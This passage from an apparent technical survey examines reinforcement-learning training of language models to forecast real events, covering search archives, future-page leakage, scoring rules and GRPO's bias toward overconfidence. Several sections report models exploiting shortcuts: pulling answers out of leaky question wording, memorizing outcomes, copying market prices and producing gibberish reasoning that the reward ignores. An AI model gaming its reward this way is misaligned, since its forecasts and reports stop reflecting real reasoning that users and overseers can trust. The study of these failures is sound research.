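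Unlike a model judge, the resolver only determines the outcome, and a formula scores the forecast against that outcome. Turtel and colleagues conclude that the resolver's mistakes add noise but don't feed the predictor's own behaviour back into the reward. That is reassuring only if the mistakes are roughly random. A resolver that outputs "no" whenever it finds no report of an event would train the predictor to give low probabilities to events the press rarely covers.

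Questions are harder to write without hindsight, because the writer doesn't know whether anyone will report a clear answer. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) wrote their questions before the events happened. Around the start of October 2025, their agents (models that can search the web over many steps) turned news stories and company forecasts into questions due to resolve by the end of the year. The agents had to search because models working from memory proposed outdated questions, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when it had already moved to 2026. Other agents kept only the questions they rated highest for quality and clarity. In January 2026, three Gemini 3 Pro agents looked up the outcomes, and a Claude Opus 4.5 agent settled any disagreements. Hindsight could not affect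 these questions, but the team had to wait more than three months for the answers.

Scheduled announcements allow a quicker method. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) takes release dates from calendars published before the question date and calculates each question's threshold from figures already public by then. One question asks whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The new figure can't influence the question's wording, even if the program writes the question after the figure is released. This method doesn't work for one-off events such as a change of prime minister.

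### A fixed bundle of articles

The OpenForesight model reads the passages it is given and can't ask for more. *Forecasting with RL*, a tutorial for users of the AI company Thinking Machines' training service, uses the simplest version of this design. Its questions come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In one sample prompt, the model receives summaries of six sources available the day before a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid on 9 July 2025, and must give the probability that Real Madrid will win. The model has no tools and outputs a single number.

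A fixed bundle of evidence is cheap and lets researchers repeat an experiment exactly. Every attempt at a question starts from the same evidence, so a difference in scores reflects how the model used it. But the model never learns to find information, and training can't make up for facts missing from the bundle, so another person or system has to do the research well. Levy had models from the search company Perplexity write background material for each question, and in one version instructed them not to include a forecast. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic had research agents study each question and then stored their findings.

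*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes what this design leaves untrained by splitting a forecaster's avoidable error into an information gap, caused by not finding the relevant evidence, and a reporting gap, caused by giving the wrong probability for the evidence it found.

Suppose an agent reads similar, thin coverage of two takeover bids. Everything published so far would justify a probability of 80% for one bid and 40% for the other, but the agent can't distinguish them from the articles it read. Its best forecast from those articles would be 60% for both, but it says 70%. On the Brier score, the information gap is the average of (0.8 − 0.6)² and (0.4 − 0.6)², or 0.04, and the reporting gap is (0.7 − 0.6)², or 0.01. Together, they make the agent's expected score 0.05 worse than that of an ideal forecaster who has read everything. If the agent were given only those articles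 and couldn't search for more, training could remove only the reporting gap.

### Search tools set to a past date

To learn to search as well, the model needs tools that work as they would have on the question date. Ye and colleagues train an agent that can search a dated news archive, read full articles and run Python code. The agent also forecasts each event from several dates. The outcome is the same each time, but the justified probability can be very different, as it was before and after Svyrydenko's nomination. One event therefore gives the agent practice with both weak and strong evidence. The news archive and the schedule of dates follow *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment that replays past events at fixed points so that every agent faces the same sequence.

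The tools can draw on a stored copy of past information or on the live web with later pages filtered out. A stored copy is safer but takes more work to build. Mantic now trains research and prediction together, and Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) explains why Mantic keeps its own databases, including 1.32 terabytes of Wikipedia's revision history. Wikipedia's public interface can search only the current encyclopedia and returns old versions one page at a time. Training runs thousands of attempts at once, and at the speeds outside data services allow, the run would have taken about nine years.

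A smaller project can build a rough cached internet from public archives, using old Wikipedia revisions for search and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine for web pages. Later news can also affect search rankings through the ranking model's training data, so *FutureSim* ranks its articles with a model that finished training in mid-2025, before the test events.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) filter the live web instead. Their system blocks prediction-market sites, drops pages dated after the cutoff and has Claude Haiku, a small model, check whether the remaining text gives away the outcome. This filtering can remove a lot of useful evidence. In one example, the agent had to estimate, as of 11 June 2026, the chance that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter blocked a Wikipedia article about the 2018 US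 withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal. A second search returned only an article from August 2024, and the agent considered in its notes what Trump might do if he won that year's election. It forecast 20% and no meeting took place, which gave it a good Brier score of 0.04. In training, an attempt like this could earn a high reward despite its poor research.

A filter that is given the answer can also distort the evidence. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes one that removes pages published too late and pages that expose the answer. Wang and colleagues point out that it withheld a legitimate forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the result. Removing correct predictions while leaving incorrect ones would push an agent toward wrong answers.

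Wang and colleagues' filter checks only whether a page's text was public by the question date, without being given the question or the answer. It withholds any page whose timing is unclear. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) similarly drops every page without a readable publication date. These rules exclude some good evidence, so Wang and colleagues reserve half the places in each list of search results for documents from a stored archive.

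### Live search on open events

If an event hasn't happened yet, there is no outcome to hide. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, train agents on open events using the ordinary web. Each day, their program collects candidate events from 72 websites, turns them into yes/no questions with templates and keeps 500 on a range of subjects. One example asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. The program then follows a daily timetable:

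1. At 20:00 it gives the agent questions that should resolve the next day. The agent makes four attempts at each, with at least one web search per attempt, and the program stores the searches, the reasoning and the final probability.
2. The program waits for the events to happen.
3. At 20:30 the next day it looks up the outcomes, using a separate procedure for each source, and fills in the missing rewards. The reward is the negative of the Brier score.
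4. GRPO updates the model from the completed records. The update covers the agent's search queries but not the pages they returned, because the model didn't write those pages.

The agent practises on the same web that it would use in real work, and the search tool can't leak the outcome because the event hasn't happened yet. The main drawback is that training is slow. Eight days gave only eight daily rounds, and the program discarded about a third of the questions because it couldn't retrieve their outcomes the next evening. Questions that resolve overnight also give little practice at forecasting months ahead, and questions that take longer to resolve would slow the feedback further. No one can repeat the run under the same conditions, either.

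FutureWorld also lets its agents see prediction-market prices, which are in effect a crowd's estimate of the probability. An agent can score well by copying the price, but doing so gives it little practice in judgement. Afifi and colleagues found that every model they tested moved towards the crowd's forecast when it could see the price, so they hide prices.

Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training on events in date order and in random order, at least with fixed passages. This suggests that live training gains little from presenting events in the order they happened. A dated archive is therefore more practical for training, because the model can learn to search and still be graded immediately. Live questions are more valuable as a final test, where protection from leaks justifies waiting for the outcomes.

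### The form of the answer

Yes/no questions are the easiest to resolve, but a guess has a good chance of being right. Chandak and colleagues argue that this makes the reward noisy, because training often reinforces bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. A name is much harder to guess, but another model has to judge whether the forecaster's answer matches the correct name. The forecaster also gives only its best guess, so the score ignores how it would divide the remaining probability among other names.

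Free-text answers also need a different reward. Under the adapted Brier score alone, a correct name given with 10% confidence earns only 1 − (0.1 − 1)² = 0.19, so the model gains little by attempting a hard question. The model trained this way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding a point for a correct name raises the reward in this example to 1.19, and with that change the model answered "Unknown" about 4% of the time.

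Training on one question format may not improve forecasts in another. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 free-text questions, on 20,000 yes/no questions, or on 10,000 of each. Free-text training improved free-text forecasts but not yes/no forecasts, yes/no training did little for free-text forecasts, and the mixture improved both. By contrast, Han and colleagues trained agents only on yes/no questions, and the agents also improved on a test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions. A likely reason is that these agents were also learning to search, which helps in any format.

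When the possible outcomes are known, a forecaster can divide its probability among them, as the agent in *AlphaBet* does. For the football match, it might give Paris Saint-Germain 50%, Real Madrid 30% and a draw 20%. Paris won, so the multi-option Brier score, which adds up the squared errors, is (0.5 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The Thinking Machines tutorial instead treats the match as three separate yes/no questions, so the three probabilities need not add up to 100%.

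For questions with a deadline, Mantic's earlier model estimated when the event would happen. It described several scenarios, gave each a weight and a spread of possible dates, and combined them. For example, when asked whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, the model might give a 20% weight to rapid escalation, with a 90% chance of an attack before the deadline, and an 80% weight to a long standoff, with a 10% chance. The combined probability would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. This approach may help the model reason about timing, but the reward still depends only on whether the attack came before the deadline.

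A numerical question gets more information from each outcome than a yes/no question does. OpenForesight leaves out numerical questions, and its matching method would suit them badly, since a forecast of 41 is nearly right if the answer is 40. Mantic's newer agent submits a probability distribution, and its reward depends partly on how much probability it placed on the actual figure. One question asks how many vessels remain in the Persian Gulf, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's most recent report as of 30 June 2026. A yes/no version asking whether the number will exceed 30 would grade a forecast the same whether the answer was 31 or 300.

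## Can a model learn from outcomes that are partly luck?

A model can learn from outcomes that are partly luck, because luck evens out over many questions and forecasting the true probability earns the best average score. On any one question, a correct forecast of 70% can still score badly, since the event does not happen three times in ten. A model therefore needs far more outcomes to learn forecasting than it needs checked answers to learn mathematics. The standard version of GRPO also adds a bias that more data does not remove.

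### Why the true probability scores best on average

Let p be the probability of an event given everything a forecaster could know on the question date, and let f be the forecast. The Brier score is (1 − f)² if the event happens, which has probability p, and f² if it does not. The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can change only (f − p)², which is zero when the forecast f equals the true probability p and positive otherwise, so reporting the true probability gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. The remaining p(1 − p) comes from outcome noise, which no forecaster could have predicted. When p is 0.7, this noise gives even a perfect forecaster an average score of 0.21. A forecaster who says 80% averages 0.22.

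In training, the model gets only one outcome per question. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% has a squared error of 0.04 and the correct forecast of 70% has 0.09, so the worse forecast gets the better reward 70% of the time. If the event doesn't happen, the correct forecast does better by a larger margin, 0.49 against 0.64. Mantic simulated the same effect with the log score in its November 2026 post for Thinking Machines. An overconfident forecast scored higher in 60% of 250 random draws, but the calibrated forecast was ahead by 1.16 on average, equivalent to putting about three times as much probability on what happened.

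### How many outcomes does it take?

A forecast of 70% scores 0.05 worse than a forecast of 80% when the event happens and 0.15 better when it does not. If the true probability is 70%, its average advantage is 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01. Luck makes that advantage vary from one question to the next with a standard deviation of 0.20 × √0.21, or about 0.092, which is nine times the average advantage.

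Over n unrelated questions, the typical chance error in the average (the standard error) is 0.092/√n. A common threshold for telling an effect from chance is two standard errors. The advantage of 0.01 reaches that threshold when n is (2 × 0.092 / 0.01)², or about 340 questions, whereas the pencil problem needed only one comparison with the answer key.

In general, detecting an error of size d in the forecast takes 16p(1 − p)/d² outcomes, so halving the error quadruples the number. For events with a true chance of 70%:

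| Error in the forecast | Expected cost in Brier score | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 0.09 | 37 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 84 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 336 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 1,344 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 8,400 |

Switching to the log score hardly helps, because the noise comes from the events, not the scoring formula. Separating 70% from 80% still takes about 310 outcomes. Researchers who test forecasters also need many questions to detect small differences. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,417 past questions that can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score. In the simplified example above, the same number of questions would detect a difference of 0.0024.

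Extra attempts at the same question don't reduce this noise, because all attempts are graded against the same outcome. In Thinking Machines' forecasting tutorial, each training step grades 32 forecasts on each of 16 questions. That makes 512 graded forecasts, as many graded answers as in a step of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, but only 16 outcomes. In the tutorial's sample run, where always forecasting 50% would earn a reward of 0.750, the validation reward of Qwen3.8-27B rose from 0.800 to 0.826 in the first 64 steps, fell to 0.807 by step 96 and finished at 0.829. Part of the dip may be chance, because the validation set has only 256 questions.

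However, the 340 outcomes can come from different questions, as long as the same change to the model would help on all of them. If a model is overconfident about everything, every question provides evidence of it, and 10,000 questions are enough to detect a general error of about two percentage points. If it misjudges only one kind of event, and the data contain 100 examples of that kind, the error must be about 18 points to be distinguishable from chance. A model can therefore learn from outcomes how confident to be in general much more easily than it can learn how a particular kind of event tends to turn out.

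Lee and colleagues describe this as a combination of noise and sparsity, and give the US presidential election as an example. It is held every four years, so 336 elections would take more than 1,300 years. Elections in other countries add to the evidence only to the extent that they work similarly.

### How standard GRPO rewards overconfidence

The calculation so far assumes that the training algorithm uses the raw scores. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In mathematics, this last step affects only how strongly the model learns from a question, because the answer key is fixed and the same attempts come out above average with or without the division. In forecasting, the standard deviation depends on how the event turned out, so the division changes how much a lucky outcome counts relative to an unlucky one.

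Suppose a model makes a group of two attempts at forecasting an event with a true chance of 0.7, answering 0.7 in one and 0.9 in the other. The reward is the negative of the Brier score.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Reward for 0.9 minus the group's mean | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
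| The same, divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Subtracting only the mean gives the forecast of 0.9 an expected advantage of −0.02, so training correctly makes it less likely. Also dividing by the standard deviation (0.04 if the event happens, 0.16 if it does not) makes the forecast's small gain and large loss equal in size. Because the gain occurs 70% of the time, the expected advantage becomes +0.4, and training makes the worse forecast more likely.

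With two attempts, the divided reward works like a contest that counts only who won. This is a known problem in traditional forecasting competitions, which give the prize to the contestant with the best total score. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, by Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, shows that no number of events is enough to ensure that contestants are roughly truthful, although many people had assumed otherwise.

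Larger groups have the same bias. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and all the attempts lie close to 0.7. A slightly higher forecast gains at a rate of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 if the event happens and loses at a rate of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 if it does not. The expected gain (0.7 × 0.6) and the expected loss (0.3 × 1.4) are both 0.42, so the forecast stays where it is. But the group's scores are also more spread out when the event does not happen, in the same ratio of 1.4 to 0.6. Dividing by the spread cancels the difference in rates, which leaves an upward push of 0.7 against a downward push of 0.3. This imbalance remains as the forecasts rise, so they continue towards 100%. Forecasts for events less likely than not move towards zero.

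In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) derived an approximate formula for the bias, assuming a large group, and then produced the bias in experiments. They made 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with a random true rate of "yes", and trained a minimal model that only picks a probability between 1% and 99%. Under standard GRPO, the model learned to predict 99% for every category with a true rate above 50% and 1% for every category below. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Both versions picked the likelier side equally often, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the fault.

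They repeated the comparison on real laboratory results, using Qwen3-4B. The model had to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in human cells. Its calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

Leaving out the division fixes the problem. The resulting advantages are on average (G − 1)/G times the correct ones, where G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts the factor is 7/8, which slows learning slightly but doesn't change its direction. Two other algorithms, RLOO and PPO, also produced well-calibrated models in these experiments. RLOO compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts, and PPO compares it with a second model's estimate of the reward. Chandak and colleagues and Mantic both train without the division.

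Bereket and Leskovec trained only with the log score. They also calculated the bias for the Brier score and found the same pattern.

### Overconfidence and gibberish in a full-scale run

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes/no questions about real events from the prediction market Polymarket. They used the negative Brier score as the reward and four attempts per question. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts on test questions were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron, the model wrote that the probability was "extremely low, almost zero" and answered 0.000. On another question, it wrote that it might be missing something but still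 answered 1.

Without the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, which is strong evidence for the diagnosis. A low share isn't good in itself, though. One test question was whether London's highest temperature on a February day would fall between 37 and 38°F, and a low probability is sensible for such a narrow range.

The undivided version had a different fault. Some of its reasoning switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or broke off into fragments. The Brier score depends only on the final number, so garbled reasoning isn't penalized as long as the model ends with a probability. A lucky outcome also reinforces whatever text came before it.

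Turtel and colleagues added safeguards to train on a further 100,000 generated questions. An automatic scorer took off points for out-of-place foreign text, gibberish and missing explanations, and could add points for a good explanation. They also limited the length of responses and stopped training early if performance got worse. With these measures, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme and garbled text was rarer. They also tried another algorithm, ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward without then dividing the result. ReMax had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared on the original 10,000 questions.

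The team showed the model each question only once, in date order. When they let a model see the same questions again, it memorized the outcomes instead of learning to forecast. Memorization is worse with noisy outcomes than in mathematics, where the memorized answer is at least correct. A model that memorizes that a 30% event happened has learned something false about similar events. The danger seems to depend on the set-up. Thinking Machines' tutorial goes through its 1,024 questions twice. Most of the improvement comes in the first pass, but the second does no lasting harm.

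Training can also become unstable for reasons other than luck in the outcomes. In its March 2026 post for Thinking Machines, Mantic reports that batches larger than 64 questions tended to destabilize training. Larger batches average over more events, so they should have helped if outcome noise were the only problem. Mantic also points to a fault in common training software, where the program that generates attempts and the program that updates the model can assign different probabilities to the same text. Outcome noise could, however, explain why Mantic found training steadier with the Brier score than with the log score, since the Brier penalty for a single surprising outcome can't exceed 1.

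### Arithmetic answers turned into coin flips

To test the effect of noise directly, Levy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on school arithmetic problems with known answers between 25 and 75. Levy compared three versions of the reward. In the regular version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the correct answer. In the randomized version, the program graded the model against either 100 or 0, with the odds set by the correct answer. If the answer was 60, the program used 100 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise. In the format-only version, the model earned a reward only for formatting its answer properly.

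After 512 problems, the regular version gave the exact answer about 75% of the time and the format-only version 67.5%. The randomized version averaged about 65% over several runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Levy concluded that the coin flips were usually harmful, but the evidence for this is thin because the randomized average was only one standard deviation below the format-only result. It was four standard deviations below the regular version's result, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

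This test is also stricter than forecasting requires. If the correct answer is 60, the test counts 58 as wrong. But a forecast of 58% when the true chance is 60% is very good, adding only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, and detecting such a difference would take 9,600 outcomes. The result mainly shows how many outcomes a model needs to learn exact probabilities.

Levy's trials on real events were more discouraging. The models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, and they were rewarded based on how questions on the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus had resolved. The models consistently ended up answering 50% to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Levy's explanation is that outcomes alone are too noisy for efficient training at that scale.

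All these experiments used standard GRPO, with the division. In a note dated 25 October 2026, Levy regrets leaving it in and says that this weakens the results on outcome-based training. In the arithmetic test, the division would have pushed answers above 50 further up and answers below 50 further down, and either shift makes an exact answer wrong. The division explains the shift to 50% forecasts less well, because it usually pushes forecasts towards the extremes. A model that gets nothing useful from its research might well settle on one number for every question, so the Wikipedia tool may have contributed as much as the reward.

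Levy's later experience supports that reading. The 2026 essay *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes training a much larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, on real outcomes with a wider set of search and data tools, and its advice includes dropping the division. The model's forecasts improved substantially, which shows that the failure in the thesis was not a general limit on learning from outcomes. The model, the tools and the reward all changed between the two projects, so we can't tell which change mattered most.

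### Less noisy rewards and what they cost

#### Market prices

Another way to reduce noise is to grade the model against an estimate of the probability instead of the outcome. The most successful experiments in Levy's thesis used the current prices of Polymarket's 512 busiest markets as the estimates. If the price is m and the forecast is f, the reward is m ln f + (1 − m) ln(1 − f), which is the log score the forecast would earn on average if the price were right. If the true probability is 70% and the price matches it, a forecast of 70% always earns a higher reward than one of 80%, so a single comparison is enough to show which is better. Levy estimates that knowing the true probabilities would make training faster by orders of magnitude.

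The drawback of training on market prices is that the model also learns the market's mistakes. Lee and colleagues argue that prices are the better label when the training data contain few similar events, and outcomes are better when they contain many. Suppose the market underrates a certain kind of event by five points, pricing it at 65% when the true chance is 70%. The squared error of the price is 0.0025 however many such events there are. The average of n outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/n, so it is the better estimate once n exceeds 84. The argument depends on the market making the same mistake repeatedly, because unrelated pricing errors would average out just as the luck in outcomes does.

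Training on market prices also generalizes poorly to other questions, according to *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*. Levy suspects that busy markets attract so much commentary that the model learns to find someone else's forecast online, which doesn't work for questions nobody has written about. If that's right, training on prices is a poor way to teach reasoning, even where it produces accurate forecasts.

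A model can also be trained on a market price from after the forecast but before the question resolves. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question asked in December about whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight by June, with an early test in February that changes the odds. Suppose the test has a 60% chance of success, and the flight then has a 90% chance after a successful test and a 40% chance after a failed one. The right forecast in December is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%. After the test, an accurate market would give either 90% or 40%. Those prices average 70%, as the outcomes do, but they vary much less than outcomes of 0 and 1. Telling a forecast of 70% from one of 80% therefore takes 96 questions with the later price as the label, instead of 336 with the outcome. The method also works for events that haven't resolved yet, if a market exists and prices them well.

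Training can also combine market prices with outcomes. Lee and colleagues describe a rule that Halawi and colleagues used in 2024. It accepts any forecast within 15 percentage points of the market price in the direction of the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, forecasts from 60% to 75% count as correct. The rule prevents extreme forecasts, but it also rejects a forecast of 90% from a model that had good reason to disagree with the market.

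#### Reference forecasts from stronger models

Most questions have no market. For its newest agent, Mantic runs several leading models on each question and combines their answers into a reference forecast, as its November 2026 post for Thinking Machines explains. The reward mixes the log score on the real outcome with the log score that the agent would expect to earn if the reference forecast were true. For a yes/no question with a reference forecast of q, a mix with weight λ on the outcome looks like this:

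r = λ × ln(probability placed on what happened) + (1 − λ) × [q ln f + (1 − q) ln(1 − f)].

A smaller λ means less noise. With equal weights, luck in the outcome has half its former effect on the reward, so if the reference is right, training needs a quarter as many outcomes, or 84 instead of 336. But the forecast with the highest expected reward is now λp + (1 − λ)q, a blend of the true probability p and the reference q. If the true chance is 70% and the reference is 60%, equal weights train the agent to forecast 65%. The outcomes still correct the stronger models' errors, but only partly, and each question now requires several runs of expensive models. This suits a company that wants a cheap agent nearly as accurate as the leading models, but it is less suitable for training a model meant to surpass them.

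#### Extra credit for a correct name

Chandak and colleagues add a point for a correct name to the adapted Brier score. This addresses a different weakness, the model's tendency to answer "Unknown" when trained on the Brier score alone. Rewarding accuracy alone led to worse calibration because the reward did not depend on the model's stated confidence. The model's average Brier score fell below zero, the score for giving every answer a confidence of 0%.

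Adding the two rewards preserves the incentive to state confidence honestly. If a guess has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is p + 2pc − c², which is highest when c equals p. The added p depends on the name guessed but not on the stated confidence, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating and has more to gain from finding a better guess. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated at 10% confidence, earns 0.01 on average under the Brier score alone and 0.11 under the combined reward, while "Unknown" at zero confidence earns nothing under either.

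The combined reward is noisier, but its signal increases more than its noise does. Showing that the 10% guess beats "Unknown" takes about 144 outcomes with the Brier score and about 43 with the combined reward. In the team's validation test, training with the combined reward gave higher accuracy than training with the Brier score alone, and an equally good Brier score. The combined reward has no obvious use for yes/no questions, which have no open-ended guess to encourage, and the team graded those with the Brier score alone.

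#### Numbers and dates

Asking for a number instead of a yes or no reduces the noise without using anyone else's opinion, and it helps most when the yes-or-no question would have a badly chosen threshold. Suppose a figure follows a bell curve of known width and the model has to learn where the centre is. Asking only whether the figure lies above the centre gives 64% as much information as the figure itself, so training needs about 1.6 times as many outcomes. If the threshold is two standard deviations from the centre, nearly every answer is the same, and training needs 7.6 times as many outcomes as it would with the figure itself.

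*we should be scaling rl on forecasting* recommends replacing "Will X happen by this date?" with "When will X happen?" and having the model write a short program that defines its full probability distribution. Levy argues that when a small model makes a large group of attempts at a yes-or-no question, the group almost always includes one forecast of 0% and one of 100%, so a reckless forecast gets the top score whatever happens. Guessing an exact date by luck is much harder. But many outcomes worth forecasting, such as who will lead a government, have no natural number attached, which limits the subjects this approach can cover.

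### Is it the same problem as predicting the next word?

Levy's essay calls learning from noisy outcomes "a solved problem" because language models already do it in pretraining. A model sometimes predicts the next token well but is penalized because the writer made a typo. Pretraining uses large learning steps at first and smaller ones later, so the final updates average over many examples and these accidents cancel out.

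The comparison with pretraining holds in principle. Pretraining scores each prediction by the log of the probability the model gave to the actual token, which is a proper scoring rule. Models trained this way learn good probabilities even though the actual token is often arbitrary, so noise alone can't prevent a model from learning to forecast.

Resolved questions provide far fewer training targets than text does. When a model learns to predict text, every token is a target, so one news article provides hundreds, while a resolved question provides only one. Chandak and colleagues' OpenForesight collection has about 52,000 questions, so it provides roughly as many outcomes as a short novel has words. Smaller learning steps make better use of the available outcomes without increasing their number.

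Reinforcement learning updates are also less precise than pretraining updates. In pretraining, each update directly raises the probability of the token that appeared. In reinforcement learning, the model may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it gives a probability, and the algorithm applies one score to the whole attempt, so a sound argument and a careless remark get the same credit. This adds noise on top of the luck in the outcome, although more attempts per question can reduce the added noise.

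Averaging also works only if chance affects each outcome independently, but events from the same months often share a cause. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic indicators from a boom may forecast badly in a downturn. Training on thousands of questions about growth and jobs in one good year would teach it to expect good years, no matter how small the learning steps became.

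## How far can the grade be trusted?

When a model forecasts who will become Ukraine's prime minister, parliament's vote decides whether the forecast was right, and persuasive reasoning can't change the vote. This is much of the appeal of using resolved events as a reward. But the training program has no direct access to the vote. It relies on a question written by a language model, a journalist's article, and another model's decision about whether the forecast matches the article. Any of these can be wrong even though the event is certain.

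### Outcomes compared with a model's opinion

The usual alternative for questions without an answer key is a model judge. Suppose a model gives a takeover a 90% chance of going through because regulators approved a similar one last year. A judge with the same articles and similar training may give this reasoning a high mark. If the regulator then blocks the deal, a resolver uses news of the decision to grade the forecast, which gets a Brier score of 0.81. Turtel and colleagues argue for grading by outcomes because the resolver has information that the judge lacks.

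A judge can also be useful for grading the reasoning behind a forecast. Han and colleagues describe a system from the company UniPat AI that forecasts live events but takes its reward from a rubric for the reasoning process. They object that this separates the reward from the real aim of accurate prediction. That's true, but a rubric can penalize a lucky guess made for bad reasons, which a reward based only on the outcome can't do.

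### Answers inside the question

A model that writes a question from a news article already has the answer and often puts it in the question. When Chandak and colleagues built OpenForesight, more than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer word for word, although they had instructed the model not to include it. Rewriting fixed about 90% of these questions, and they removed the rest with a text search.

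In the team's filtering experiment, training on raw questions made the model a worse forecaster. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more than training on 30,000 rewritten ones, and took a third as many steps. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, attributes the harm from the raw questions to shortcuts. If many questions contain their own answers, an attempt that picks a name out of the resolution criteria gets a higher reward than one that weighs the evidence. GRPO then reinforces picking out names, which is useless on questions that don't give away the answer. The experiment is less informative about the other filters, because the 10,000 questions all came from *Forbes*, so the choice of outlet may have contributed to the result, and the validation set had only 207 questions.

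The wording of a question can also give away the answer without stating it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined yes/no questions that another team generated from news reports. Even weak classifiers, which look for simple patterns in the data, got more than 80% of them right. One question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would ask this unless it had happened, or unless a program had altered the details of a real report to produce a "no". Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that collection are too specific in this way, though they call this judgement subjective.

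### Pages from the future

Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but the filters often let later information through. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, the researchers retrieved about 100 pages that should have predated it and had a language model rate how much each page revealed about later events. On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with major leakage, and 41% had a page that gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The model's ratings matched human ones on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but leakage is clearly common.

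Most of the leaks have ordinary causes. For a question from November 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017, whose owners had kept adding launches until 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose main text was fine but whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. A third kind of leak, in which a page reveals the answer by omission, is harder to filter. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search found a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and included no such war.

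El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions for which at least one page gave the answer. With clean pages, its average Brier score was 0.242, about the same as always forecasting 50%. With the pages that leaked most, it was 0.108. This kind of leakage inflates a model's test scores, and in training it also teaches the model to look for pages that won't exist when it forecasts events that haven't happened yet.

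Even if no page contains information from after the question date, a search engine's ranking of the pages can leak it. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about US politics, a connection that became strong only after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 favoured results about the city's virology institute. A frozen archive like OpenForesight's prevents later edits to pages but doesn't fully solve this problem. Chandak and colleagues rank its passages with a Qwen3 model, which may have learned from text written after the question date.

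Late reporting also causes leaks, because OpenForesight's month-long gap doesn't cover a scientific result that a newspaper reports several months after its announcement. For their final test, Chandak and colleagues had a model with web search look for the earliest date on which each answer was known, and kept only the 64% of questions that were still open when the test period began. They didn't check the training questions this way because it would have cost too much. Similarly, in Turtel and colleagues' Polymarket experiment, a model screened the news in the test questions for leaks but not the news in the training questions. In both cases, the reported results are better protected from leaks than what the model learns.

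#### Outcomes the model remembers

A model may also recall an outcome from its own training text. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 reported no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November 2023, it produced the correct date of 15 November. It could have guessed the date, since newspapers in October were discussing a possible visit. OpenForesight has the same uncertainty, because its questions start in January 2024 and Qwen3 models sometimes give June 2024 as their cutoff.

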